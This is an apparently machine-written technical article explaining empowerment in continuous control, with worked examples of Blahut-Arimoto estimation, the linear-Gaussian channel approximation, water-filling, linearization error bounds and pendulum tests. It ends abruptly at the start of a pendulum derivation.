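# Linearized and Gaussian-Channel Approximations of Empowerment in Continuous Control

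## Empowerment and the difficulty of computing it in continuous systems

Empowerment measures how much an agent, such as a robot or a simulated animal, can influence what happens to it next. It assigns a number of bits to each state of a system. The number is zero where every action has the same result, and it grows with the number of different results the agent can reliably bring about. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in *Empowerment* as a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. They had in mind resources as different as the sugar around a bacterium and the money in a bank account, where having more means having more options.

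Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) later applied the idea to control engineering in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They simulated a pendulum whose motor always pushed towards the state with the highest empowerment. The pendulum swung up and stayed balanced, although nobody had specified upright as the goal.

Empowerment is a channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, and no formula for it exists for most continuous systems. A common approach, the linear-Gaussian approximation, replaces the true dynamics with a matrix that is valid near some reference motion, adds Gaussian noise, and applies the known capacity formula for such channels. An agent uses empowerment to choose between states, so the approximation is useful if it ranks states in the same order as the true capacity. It is hard to judge whether it does without knowing what the true capacity is and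 how else to estimate it.

### Counting bits in a grid

A channel takes an input and produces an output, possibly with noise. For empowerment the input is an action $A$ and the output is the state $S$ that follows. The entropy of the output, $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$, measures an observer's average uncertainty about the state. The conditional entropy $H(S|A)$ is the uncertainty left for an observer who knows which action the agent took. Mutual information is the difference between them:

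$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S|A)$$

Its value depends on how often the agent picks each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest value over all probability distributions on the actions. Klyubin and his co-authors applied this to a sequence of $n$ actions and the agent's sensor reading at the end of it. For an agent that senses the full state and starts from $s_0$, the $n$-step empowerment is

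$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s_0) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s_0)$$

The length of time covered by the sequence is the horizon.

The first example in the survey chapter *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) is a grid maze, where empowerment is easy to calculate in bits. The agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a step into a wall has no effect. The moves are deterministic, so $H(S|A)$ is zero, and the agent maximizes $H(S)$ by making all reachable cells equally likely. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, a result that *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates for discrete deterministic systems in general.

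With one step, an agent in the open can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and it can reach only 3 cells, or 1.58 bits. With two steps there are 25 action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so the agent can reach 13 cells in the open (3.70 bits) and 6 in the corner (2.58 bits). In the survey's 10 by 10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits at the most cramped spot, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits at the best one, where it can reach 46.

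The maximization matters even here. An agent in the open that chose its 25 two-step sequences equally often would get 3.54 bits instead of 3.70, because five of them end where it started. The gap can be much larger. Jung and colleagues describe a state with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. Choosing the actions with equal probability gives about 0.08 bits, but the capacity is 1 bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

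They also work through a three-state system in which one state is a trap. From a state with two distinct one-step outcomes, giving every five-step action sequence equal probability yields only 1.14 effective outcomes, compared with 2 at capacity, because most of the sequences end in the trap.

### Why continuous states need noise and a limit on actions

Suppose the state is a real number that the agent can set exactly to any value between 0 and 1. If it can choose between 0.1 and 0.2, it can also choose between 0.11 and 0.12, and so on. Each further decimal digit adds 3.32 bits without limit, so the capacity is infinite. A computer simulation gives a finite value because the program tries only a finite number of action sequences. Nearly all of them end in slightly different states, so empowerment is about the logarithm of the number of sequences wherever the agent stands. Salge and colleagues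 call such a value meaningless, and it cannot be used to rank states because it is nearly the same for all of them.

Noise makes empowerment finite. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the outcome, an observer will almost never confuse two outcomes that are 0.06 apart. Between 0 and 1 there is room for 17 outcomes with this spacing, which is about 4 bits. With half the noise, there is room for 34, and the agent gains one more bit.

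Widening the range of actions increases the channel capacity, and if that range is unbounded, the capacity is too, however noisy the system. The usual remedy is a power limit $P$ on the mean squared size of the action sequence: $E[\lVert A\rVert^2] \le P$. "Power" here need not mean physical power. Salge and colleagues say they chose the quadratic form for tractability, and that other limits would probably suit a real robot's actuators better. Recent work still takes this approach. For example, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) combines sensor noise with a power constraint.

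Every finite value of continuous empowerment depends on the noise level and energy budget that researchers choose. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) ask researchers to report the noise model and hold it fixed when comparing systems. They also prefer a curve of empowerment against the energy budget to a single value.

It would be less of a worry if the noise level shifted all states by the same amount and left their order alone. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to the safe training of mobile agents, argues that it does. For one real-valued state variable with deterministic dynamics and added noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, the paper's result for the capacity of a state $s$ (in nats, units of 1.44 bits) is equivalent to

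$$C(s) = \max_{p(a)} h\big(g(s,A)\big) - \ln\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$$

where $g$ is the noiseless outcome and $h$ is differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of $H$. The last two terms are the same in every state, so they drop out of any comparison.

The argument holds only while the noise is small relative to the spread of outcomes, because the exact first term is the entropy of the noisy outcome. With more than one state variable, the noise level can also change which of two states has higher empowerment. For example, actions might spread the outcome along a line of length 1 from one state and over a square with sides of 0.1 from another. If noise blurs differences smaller than 0.05, the line holds about 20 distinguishable outcomes and the square about 4. If it blurs only differences smaller than 0.001, the line holds 1,000 and the square 10,000. Counting outcomes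 this way is crude, but the ranking does reverse when only the noise changes.

### The slower reference methods

The standard way to compute a capacity without a formula is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published separately in 1972. For $N$ action sequences it runs as follows:

1. Give every sequence the same probability, $p_v = 1/N$.
2. For each sequence $a_v$, measure how far its outcomes differ from the average over all sequences: $d_v = \sum_s p(s|a_v)\,\ln\frac{p(s|a_v)}{\sum_i p(s|a_i)\,p_i}$.
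3. Multiply each $p_v$ by $e^{d_v}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one.
4. Recompute $d_v$, take $\sum_v p_v d_v$ as the estimate of the capacity, and return to step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, the odd one out has $d = \ln 100$, so its weight goes from 0.01 to 1. The combined weight of the other 99 goes from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, each outcome has probability one half, and the algorithm has found the full bit in a single round, though it takes more rounds for noisy channels.

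For continuous states, the sum in step 2 becomes an integral over the whole state space, which is the computationally demanding part. The simplest way to avoid the integral is binning, which divides the state space into cells and treats the system as discrete. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) used a discretized state space in *Keep Your Options Open* to compute empowerment for a pole hinged to a moving cart, according to Jung and colleagues.

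Binning can make equivalent states look different. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves 0.2 per step along a line while the program rounds its position to the nearest integer. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent seems to have a choice at 1.5 and none at 1.0, even though the line is the same everywhere. Finer bins reduce this artefact but need many more samples. With too few samples, each action appears to lead to a different outcome, and every state gets the maximum empowerment estimate.

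Jung and colleagues kept the Blahut-Arimoto iteration but estimated the integral by Monte Carlo sampling instead of using bins. Their method requires a probability density of outcomes for each action sequence that is easy to sample from, such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. In their experiments, they used a single Gaussian per sequence, with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$. The program draws samples from each Gaussian, computes the density of each sample under the other sequences' Gaussians, and averages the logarithm in step 2 over the samples.

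In this form, Jung's method assumes only that the outcomes of each action sequence have a Gaussian spread around their mean. The mean can be computed by running the full nonlinear dynamics with that sequence, so it can curve or level off as the actions grow. Both the mean and the covariance may differ between sequences. The linear-Gaussian approximation also assumes that a single matrix maps every action sequence to its mean outcome and that the noise is the same for all sequences. These added assumptions give it a closed formula, which makes it faster to compute. Jung's method doesn't need them, so it can serve as a check on the approximation.

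This sampling method is still an approximation, because it restricts actions to a finite list, which takes the place of the power limit. For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues used five torques over three steps, or 125 sequences, so no state could score above $\log_2 125 \approx 6.97$ bits. An agent that could also use all the torques in between would have at least as much capacity under the same noise, so the finite list gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Sampling error can also affect control. In a bicycle simulation, the empowerment-driven rider recovered from an initial roll to one side but fell when the same roll went the other way. With more samples, it recovered from both.

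The other drawback is the amount of computation, which in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. With the 200 samples per sequence used in the experiments, the pendulum requires about 3 million terms per state. The acrobot, a two-link robot resembling a gymnast on a bar, has 243 sequences and requires nearly 12 million. Salge and colleagues note that all these applications had to run offline, so the method is unsuitable for a robot that must decide in real time.

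The experimenter still has to choose how much noise to add. Jung and colleagues did this by trial and error, using a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and the acrobot and 0.001 for the bicycle. Too little noise makes all the outcomes count as distinct, so the empowerment values cluster at their maximum, while too much makes different outcomes hard to tell apart.

### Probing actions and executed actions

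Any controller based on empowerment involves both the actions the agent carries out and probing actions, which are the action sequences inside the maximization. The controller uses the probing actions to measure what the agent could do from a state, and the agent never carries them out as part of the measurement. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximizing distribution as a device for scoring a state rather than a model of behaviour.

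At each time step, Jung's controller computes the empowerment of the state that would follow each available action, then executes the action that leads to the highest value. In continuous settings, the controller can instead push in the direction in which empowerment rises fastest, as in the classical algorithm described in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026). The actions the agent executes can differ from the probing sequences used to compute empowerment. When a pendulum is balanced, many of the probing sequences would knock it over, and they add to the empowerment score because they lead to distinct outcomes, but the agent makes small corrections that keep it upright.

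For the same reason, ranking states correctly by empowerment matters more than getting the values in bits right. If an approximation overestimated every state's empowerment by 2 bits, the agent would behave as before. But an error of a tenth of a bit in the estimate for one of two nearly equal states could make the agent move toward the wrong one.

### Open-loop empowerment and feedback

The standard definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes each probing sequence of actions in advance and runs it without reacting to what happens. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that allowing feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation.

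In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) found a case where open-loop and feedback-aware empowerment differ greatly. Their agent stands on the left of a grid, and a three-step bridge over deadly water leads to a bigger area on the right. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment dips on the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water, so an agent that climbs the empowerment gradient stays on the left. Process empowerment, their feedback-aware version, maximizes over policies that choose each probing action based on the states observed so far, and it counts those intermediate states, along with the actions, as input to the channel. It rises steadily across the bridge. They note that the higher score does not purely reflect control, because including the observed states also brings in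 some of the effect of the wind.

In a deterministic system the two versions are equal, because the actions already determine every intermediate state and feedback adds no information. The same is true of a continuous model in which noise enters only at the final reading. Where noise disturbs the motion along the way, open-loop empowerment may underrate states from which the agent could correct its course, even if its capacity is computed exactly. How much this matters in continuous control is unknown. Tiomkin and colleagues tested process empowerment only in discrete environments and left the continuous case to future work.

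## How linearization gives empowerment a closed formula

In *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012) developed the linear-Gaussian approximation as a faster alternative to the Blahut-Arimoto methods. They report that mapping a pendulum's empowerment more than two time steps ahead took days with those methods and less than a second with the new one.

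A cart on a straight track is a convenient example. Its state consists of a position $x$ and a velocity $v$. In each time step the cart moves by its current velocity, friction leaves three quarters of that velocity, and the agent's push $a$ is added to it:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = 0.75\,v_k + a_k$$

The agent pushes twice, and the horizon ends after the second step.

### From the nominal trajectory to a channel matrix

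Let $s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$ be the dynamics without noise. The first step is to set all the actions to zero and run this model forward from the starting state $s_0$. The states it passes through, $\bar s_0, \bar s_1, \dots, \bar s_n$, form the nominal trajectory. For example, the cart coasts and slows down, and a pendulum released from the side swings. This step uses the full nonlinear dynamics. The method is linear only in the deviations from the nominal trajectory, as Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. The nominal actions need not be zero, and *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* optimizes them.

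The second step is to work out how a small action changes this motion. That takes two matrices of partial derivatives, or Jacobians, at each point of the nominal trajectory: $F_k = \partial f/\partial s$ for the effect of a change in the state, and $G_k = \partial f/\partial a$ for the effect of an action. If $\delta_k$ is the deviation from the nominal state at step $k$, then to first order

$$\delta_{k+1} = F_k\,\delta_k + G_k\,a_k$$

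The deviation starts at zero. Applying the rule three times gives

$$\delta_3 = F_2F_1G_0\,a_0 + F_2G_1\,a_1 + G_2\,a_2$$

In the first term, $G_0$ turns the first action into a change of state, and $F_1$ and $F_2$ carry that change through the remaining steps. The last action has no later steps to pass through, so its term contains only $G_2$. Placing these products side by side gives the channel matrix for $n$ steps:

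$$T = \big[\,F_{n-1}\cdots F_1G_0 \;\big|\; \cdots \;\big|\; F_{n-1}G_{n-2} \;\big|\; G_{n-1}\,\big]$$

The final state is then approximately $\bar s_n + TA$, where $A$ is the action sequence written as one column. The entries of $T$ are exact derivatives at the nominal trajectory, so $T$ is a tangent channel matrix. One can also fit a matrix to sampled actions and outcomes, but that matrix averages over the sampled range.

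For the cart, the Jacobians are the same at every step:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \big[\,FG \;\big|\; G\,\big] = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.75 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows that a first push of size 1 leaves the cart 1 unit further along and 0.75 units faster than it would be without that push. The second push changes only the velocity, because the cart has no time left to move.

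This matrix is the same wherever the cart starts, so the cart's empowerment is also the same everywhere. In a nonlinear system, the Jacobians depend on the states along the nominal trajectory, so $T$ depends on $s_0$. If the noise is the same everywhere, all differences in the approximated empowerment between states come from this dependence.

An agent may not sense its whole state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* handles this by multiplying $T$ by a sensor matrix that selects what the agent observes. A sensor that measures only the cart's position would keep the first row of $T$ and discard the second.

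Most physical systems move continuously, so the modeller chooses the length of the time step. Tiomkin and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on a pendulum with a half-second horizon. They repeatedly halved the step at three starting states, and the empowerment estimate converged for each one. Finer steps require only modest extra computation, because they add columns to $T$ but no rows, and the number of non-zero singular values cannot exceed the number of rows.

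### Adding noise and making it equal in all directions

The third step is to add Gaussian noise $Z$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma_z$ to the outcome:

$$S_n = \bar s_n + TA + Z$$

The nominal final state $\bar s_n$ shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it does not affect the mutual information and we can drop it. For the cart, suppose the position and velocity noise are independent, with variances of 0.4 and 0.625 respectively.

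Noise may come from the sensor that reads the final state or from disturbances along the way. Tiomkin and colleagues include both. A disturbance early in the motion passes through the same Jacobians as an early action. If a disturbance with covariance $Q$ enters the state at every step and the sensor noise has covariance $R$, the total is

$$\Sigma_z = R + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \Phi_k\,Q\,\Phi_k^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \Phi_k = F_{n-1}\cdots F_{k+1}$$

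with $\Phi_{n-1}$ equal to the identity matrix. This covariance can vary with the starting state, but within the approximation it does not depend on the actions. In a state where small pushes have large effects, small disturbances tend to have large effects too, which offsets part of the agent's advantage.

The fourth step rescales the outcome so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. If the noise components are independent, it is enough to divide each state variable by the standard deviation of its own noise, as Salge and colleagues do. Correlated noise requires multiplication by the matrix $\Sigma_z^{-1/2}$. The mutual information stays the same because an observer could always undo the scaling. The rescaled channel matrix is

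$$M = \Sigma_z^{-1/2}\,T$$

and for the cart it is approximately

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1.58 & 0\\ 0.95 & 1.26\end{pmatrix}$$

Rescaling makes the noise equal in all directions, so its components stay uncorrelated when the next step rotates the axes of the state space. Without rescaling, noise that is larger in one direction than another could have correlated components after the rotation, and they could no longer be treated as separate channels.

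Rescaling also makes $M$ independent of the choice of units. Measuring the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres would make the corresponding entries of $T$ a hundred times larger, which would change its singular values. The standard deviation of the position noise would grow by the same factor, so $M$ would not change. This no longer holds if a researcher sets the noise variance to 1 by default without specifying the units.

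If some component of the outcome has no noise, the rescaling divides by zero. Salge and colleagues note that the capacity is then infinite, unless the actions have no effect on that component.

### Separate channels and water-filling

The fifth step is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection):

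$$M = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

$\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix containing the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Measuring the actions along the columns of $V$ and the rescaled outcomes along the columns of $U$ turns the system into separate channels with one input and one output each:

$$Y_i = \sigma_i B_i + N_i$$

Here $B_i$ is the component of the action sequence along the $i$-th direction, and $N_i$ is noise with variance 1. Rotation preserves the Euclidean norm of the action sequence, so the power limit still applies to the sum of the mean squares of the $B_i$.

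The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of $MM^{\mathsf T}$. For the cart,

$$MM^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which has eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the singular values are 2 and 1. The direction with the stronger effect is a push followed by another half as strong in the same direction. It leaves the cart both further along and faster. The weaker direction is a push followed by one twice as strong the other way, and it leaves the cart further along but slower. For the same total squared effort, the first sequence moves the outcome twice as far as the second, measured against the noise.

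The capacity of one such channel follows from the variance of its output. If $B_i$ has variance $p_i$, the output has variance $1 + \sigma_i^2 p_i$. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e \times \text{variance})$. A Gaussian input produces a Gaussian output, so it achieves this maximum. Subtracting the entropy of the noise, which has variance 1, leaves $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma_i^2 p_i)$. Adding the channels together gives the formula for linear-Gaussian empowerment:

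$$C = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\;\sum_i p_i = P}\; \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1 + \sigma_i^2 p_i\big)$$

The last step is to divide the power limit $P$ among the channels. A little extra power in channel $i$ raises the capacity at a rate proportional to $1/(1/\sigma_i^2 + p_i)$. If this rate were higher in one active channel than in another, moving power to it would increase the total. At the optimum, therefore, $1/\sigma_i^2 + p_i$ has the same value $\lambda$ in every active channel:

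$$p_i = \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda - 1/\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The name water-filling comes from the picture of a vessel with an uneven floor whose height is $1/\sigma_i^2$ in section $i$. Water poured in settles at the level $\lambda$, and its depth in section $i$ is the power that channel $i$ receives. The floor height is a noise variance, because dividing $Y_i$ by $\sigma_i$ gives the action plus noise of variance $1/\sigma_i^2$. *Feedback Capacity of Stationary Gaussian Channels* derives the same rule in this form, with the power filling up the eigenvalues of the noise.

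The cart's two floors are at 0.25 and 1. All the power goes to the first channel until its level reaches 1, which happens at $P = 0.75$. Beyond that point the second channel opens and the two share any further power equally. At $P = 1$ the level is 1.125, and the shares are 0.875 and 0.125. The capacity is

$$C = \tfrac12\log_2(1 + 4\times 0.875) + \tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1\times 0.125) \approx 1.085 + 0.085 = 1.17 \text{ bits}$$

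Putting all the power in the first channel would give 1.16 bits, and dividing it equally would give 1.08. The second channel adds very little when it first starts receiving power, but the two contributions become comparable at larger power limits. At $P = 100$ the first channel carries 3.83 bits and the second 2.83. A state with one large singular value can therefore have higher empowerment than a more balanced state at a low power limit, but lower empowerment at a higher one.

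### Why the singular value is squared

Three papers print this formula without squaring the singular value. Salge and colleagues write $\sigma_i P_i$ where the derivation gives $\sigma_i^2 P_i$. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, and also use $1/\sigma_i$ instead of $1/\sigma_i^2$ in the water-filling rule. Tiomkin and colleagues' formula has the same form, with $\rho_i$ for the singular value and $\sigma_i$ for the power. The formula would be correct if $\sigma_i$ in the first two papers and $\rho_i$ in the third stood for the eigenvalues of $MM^{\mathsf T}$, but all three papers call them singular values.

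The singular value is squared because it multiplies the size of an action, while power is the mean square of that size. If an action has a typical size of $\sqrt{p_i}$, its effect has a typical size of $\sigma_i\sqrt{p_i}$ and a variance of $\sigma_i^2 p_i$. Capacity depends on the ratio of this variance to the noise variance.

Changing the units of the action gives an independent check that the singular values should be squared. If the cart's pushes are measured in units half as large, the number for each push doubles, so $P$ goes from 1 to 4 and the singular values fall from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5. The products $\sigma_i^2 P$ do not change, so the capacity is still 1.17 bits. The formula without the square gives 0.82 bits in the old units and 1.31 in the new ones. Mutual information cannot depend on the units of the actions, so the unsquared formula cannot be the capacity if $\sigma_i$ is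 a singular value.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which shares three authors with Tiomkin's 2024 paper, avoids the problem by writing the capacity with determinants. In the notation used here, and with the whole state observed, its formula is

$$C = \max_{\Sigma_A:\;\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A \le P}\; \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\big|\,T\Sigma_A T^{\mathsf T} + \Sigma_z\,\big|}{|\Sigma_z|}$$

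where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of the action sequence. The channel matrix appears twice, once on each side of $\Sigma_A$, and substituting its singular value decomposition produces $\sigma_i^2$. Software for communications engineering follows the same convention. The water-filling routine in pyphysim, a Python library, takes the power gains of the channels as its input, and these are squares of amplitude gains.

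The discrepancy is in the printed formulas, and a program may still have computed the squares. Leaving out the square changes both the scale and the power at which a channel opens. The cart's second channel would open at $P = 0.5$ instead of 0.75. Such a shift can matter for the pendulum, because its ranking of states depends on the power limit.

### When the formula is exact

The formula gives the exact capacity when three conditions hold, as they do for the cart: the final state is a linear function of the action sequence plus a constant; the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the actions; and the only restriction on the actions is a limit on their mean squared size.

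Under these conditions, the Gaussian distribution of probing actions follows from the derivation, although *Multi-Agent Empowerment* lists it as a separate assumption. No other distribution could do better on a linear channel with this noise and this limit. In a nonlinear system, a Gaussian is not guaranteed to be optimal, and the best probing distribution may be very different.

The linearity condition applies to the map from actions to the final state, so the dynamics can be nonlinear in other respects. Tiomkin and colleagues consider systems in which the action enters linearly, multiplied by a gain that may depend on the state. Over a single discrete time step, the next state is exactly linear in the action, however the dynamics depend on the current state. The map becomes nonlinear from the second step on, because the first action changes the state on which the later dynamics depend.

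The second condition fails if, for example, a motor shakes more when it pushes harder. The third fails if the motor has a maximum force. Any set of action sequences whose squared size never exceeds $P$ also meets the limit on the mean, but the reverse is not true. For a channel that is linear within that range, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the capacity of an agent with a hard bound.

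Earlier work on linear systems could use the exact dynamics. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) calculated the empowerment of linear stochastic systems by water-filling, and suggested treating nonlinear systems as locally linear, with matrices that vary over time. For nonlinear systems, even if the formula is calculated accurately, the accuracy of the result depends on how well the linear model approximates the dynamics.

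Zhao and colleagues tested a newer estimator, which uses neural networks to produce a channel matrix from samples, by comparing its pendulum landscape with what they call the ground truth. They calculated this ground truth from a tangent channel matrix. The close match is evidence that the networks learned a similar linear channel, but the comparison cannot reveal errors caused by linearizing.

### How large the neglected terms can be

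*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* calls linearization around zero control reasonable for sufficiently small control magnitudes, and Tiomkin and colleagues assume that $P$ is suitably small. A Taylor expansion makes this more specific. Let $g(a)$ be the noiseless final state after the action sequence $a$. In rescaled units, its deviation from the nominal final state is

$$\Sigma_z^{-1/2}\big(g(a) - \bar s_n\big) = Ma + r(a), \qquad \lVert r(a)\rVert \le \tfrac12\,\kappa\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

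The remainder $r(a)$ is what the approximation leaves out, and the curvature $\kappa$ is the largest second derivative of the rescaled outcome in any direction. Since the mean of $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is at most $P$, the mean size of the remainder is at most $\tfrac12\kappa P$. The linear effect in channel $i$ has a typical size of $\sigma_i\sqrt{p_i}$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. This suggests a test with two parts:

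$$\kappa P \ll \sigma_i\sqrt{p_i} \ \text{ in every channel that matters}, \qquad \kappa P \ll 1$$

Comparing the remainder with the linear term and comparing it with the noise detect different errors. The first comparison matters where the actions have almost no first-order effect. The approximation then assigns almost no empowerment, and even a remainder well below the noise may account for most of the true value. The second matters where the remainder moves the outcome in a direction the agent cannot reach under the linear model. The remainder could be small beside the linear effect in the other directions and still give the agent a choice of outcomes that an observer can tell apart.

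For the cart at $P = 1$, the typical linear effects are 1.87 in the first channel and 0.35 in the second. If a version of the cart with nonlinear friction had the same channel matrix and a curvature of 0.7, the bound on the mean remainder would be 0.35. That is much smaller than the effect in the first channel but as large as the effect in the second, so the estimate of 0.085 bits for the second channel would be unreliable.

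Lowering the power limit $P$ makes the linear effect in the strongest channel larger relative to the bound on the remainder, provided that effect is not zero. Once only that channel receives power, the bound shrinks in proportion to $P$ and the linear effect only in proportion to $\sqrt P$. In a weaker channel, the linear effect can shrink faster than the bound, because water-filling reduces the channel's power proportionally faster than $P$ falls. For the cart with nonlinear friction, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.8 cuts the linear effect in the second channel from 0.35 to 0.16, but the bound on the mean remainder only from 0.35 to 0.28. At $P = 0.8$, that channel contributes less than 0.02 bits to the formula's result, and at $P = 0.75$ it receives no power.

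A longer horizon can also make the linear approximation less accurate, because later dynamics can amplify an early deviation and add further nonlinearity. Salge and colleagues found that most problems with their pendulum appeared when the power or the time step became too large. They thought linearization errors were a likely cause, along with real changes in what the agent could do.

The curvature bound $\kappa$ has to hold over the whole range of probing actions. If a motor responds linearly up to its maximum force, the second derivative at the nominal trajectory is zero, even though the response levels off at larger actions. A collision can produce a sudden change for which no finite $\kappa$ exists. Salge and colleagues regard collisions as the most critical problem for the method.

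A researcher with a simulator can check the remainder without calculating second derivatives by running the full dynamics once with an action sequence $a$ and once with $-a$. Half the difference between the two final states should be close to $Ta$, and their average should be close to the nominal final state. The first comparison reveals a response that levels off equally in both directions, and the second reveals one that bends to one side. Good sequences to try are those along the columns of $V$, scaled to the amplitude that matches their water-filling power and to two or three times that amplitude, since a Gaussian distribution sometimes produces actions that large.

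The linear estimate can pass this check and still be wrong, because a limit on the mean square allows an agent to include very large actions among its probing sequences as long as it uses them rarely. If such an action reaches a distinct outcome far from the nominal one, it adds to the true capacity. The addition is usually small when $P$ is small, because the agent can use the action only rarely, but it may matter where the linear estimate is close to zero.

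### Which errors change the order of states

The error can be positive or negative. Suppose an agent turns a wheel of radius 1 by $a$ radians, and a sensor measures the height of a mark on the rim with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

If the mark starts at the side of the wheel, its height relative to the axle is $\sin a$. The slope at $a = 0$ is 1, which becomes a singular value of 10 after rescaling. With $P = 100$, the formula gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 100\times100) \approx 6.64$ bits. But the height stays between $-1$ and 1, so its mean square cannot exceed 1, and the true capacity is at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1/0.01) \approx 3.33$ bits. The approximation is at least 3.3 bits too high because, in the linear model, the mark keeps rising as the wheel turns.

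If the mark starts at the top, its height is $\cos a$ and the slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so the formula gives zero empowerment at every power limit. An agent that leaves the wheel alone half the time and gives it a half turn otherwise has a mean squared action of about 4.9. The two outcomes are 20 standard deviations apart, so the true capacity at that power limit is at least 1 bit, apart from a negligible chance of confusing them. The linear-Gaussian approximation is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment in general.

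Whether such errors affect a controller depends on how they vary. Let $C(s)$ be the true capacity at state $s$, and let $e(s)$ be the approximate value minus the true one. If $s$ is truly the better of two states, the approximation reverses their order when

$$e(s') - e(s) > C(s) - C(s') > 0$$

An approximation can reverse the ranking of two states only if its errors at those states differ, because equal errors cancel out. Different errors do not always reverse the ranking, however. For example, an approximation that doubled every empowerment value would have larger errors at states with higher empowerment but would not change their order.

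Adding a second device shows that the approximation can rank two states in the wrong order. From another state, the agent moves a slider whose position is $0.5a$, with the same sensor noise and no end stop. The slider is linear, so its estimate of 5.64 bits at $P = 100$ is exact. The approximation ranks the wheel with the mark at the side higher, at 6.64 bits, although the wheel's true capacity is at most 3.33 bits. At $P = 0.01$, the typical turn is only a tenth of a radian, and the wheel behaves almost linearly. The estimates are then 0.5 bits for the wheel and 0.16 for the slider, which is the correct order. In rescaled units, the wheel's curvature is 10, so $\kappa P$ is 0.1 at $P = 0.01$, compared with a linear effect of 1 and noise of 1. At $P = 100$, $\kappa P$ is 1,000, compared with a linear effect of 100 and the same noise.

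A controller that follows the empowerment gradient compares nearby states, so its choice depends on how steeply the true capacity and the approximation error change between them. Along any given direction, the approximate gradient has the wrong sign if the error slopes the opposite way from the true capacity and more steeply. Near a smooth peak, the true capacity is almost flat, so even a gently sloping error can shift the approximation's peak. The agent will then settle beside the best state, at a distance that depends on the slope of the error and how sharply the true peak curves.

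## The pendulum: how the torque limit changes the ranking

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is the usual test case for empowerment in continuous systems. Its state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, so a two-dimensional plot can show empowerment for every state. In most of these experiments the pendulum is underpowered, meaning that the motor is too weak to lift it straight up from rest. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg on a rod 1 metre long. Holding it horizontal takes a torque of 9.81 newton metres, and the motor supplies at most 5. A constant torque can be lower than this holding torque and still lift the pendulum, because the pendulum gathers speed on the way up, but even without friction it must be about 7.1 newton metres, or 72% of the holding torque.

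An underpowered pendulum has to swing back and forth to gather energy. *Safe Optimal Control using Log Barrier Constrained iLQR* (2026) shows the effect of a torque limit on a conventional controller whose goal is the upright position. Without a limit, the controller pushes the pendulum directly to the top. With a limit of 1 newton metre, it makes a small swing one way and a much larger one the other way before the final push. An empowerment-driven controller has to find this manoeuvre from the empowerment landscape alone. Jung and colleagues' controller did so, following nearly the same path as an optimal controller programmed to reach the top as fast as possible.

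Jung's method is slow, however, so Salge and colleagues used the pendulum to test whether the linear-Gaussian approximation could replace it. They also found that the approximation's ranking of the pendulum's states changes with the power limit.

### The matrix for three pushes

Let $\phi$ be the angle from the upright position, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $u$ the acceleration that the motor adds. Salge and colleagues advance the pendulum in steps of length $\Delta t$:

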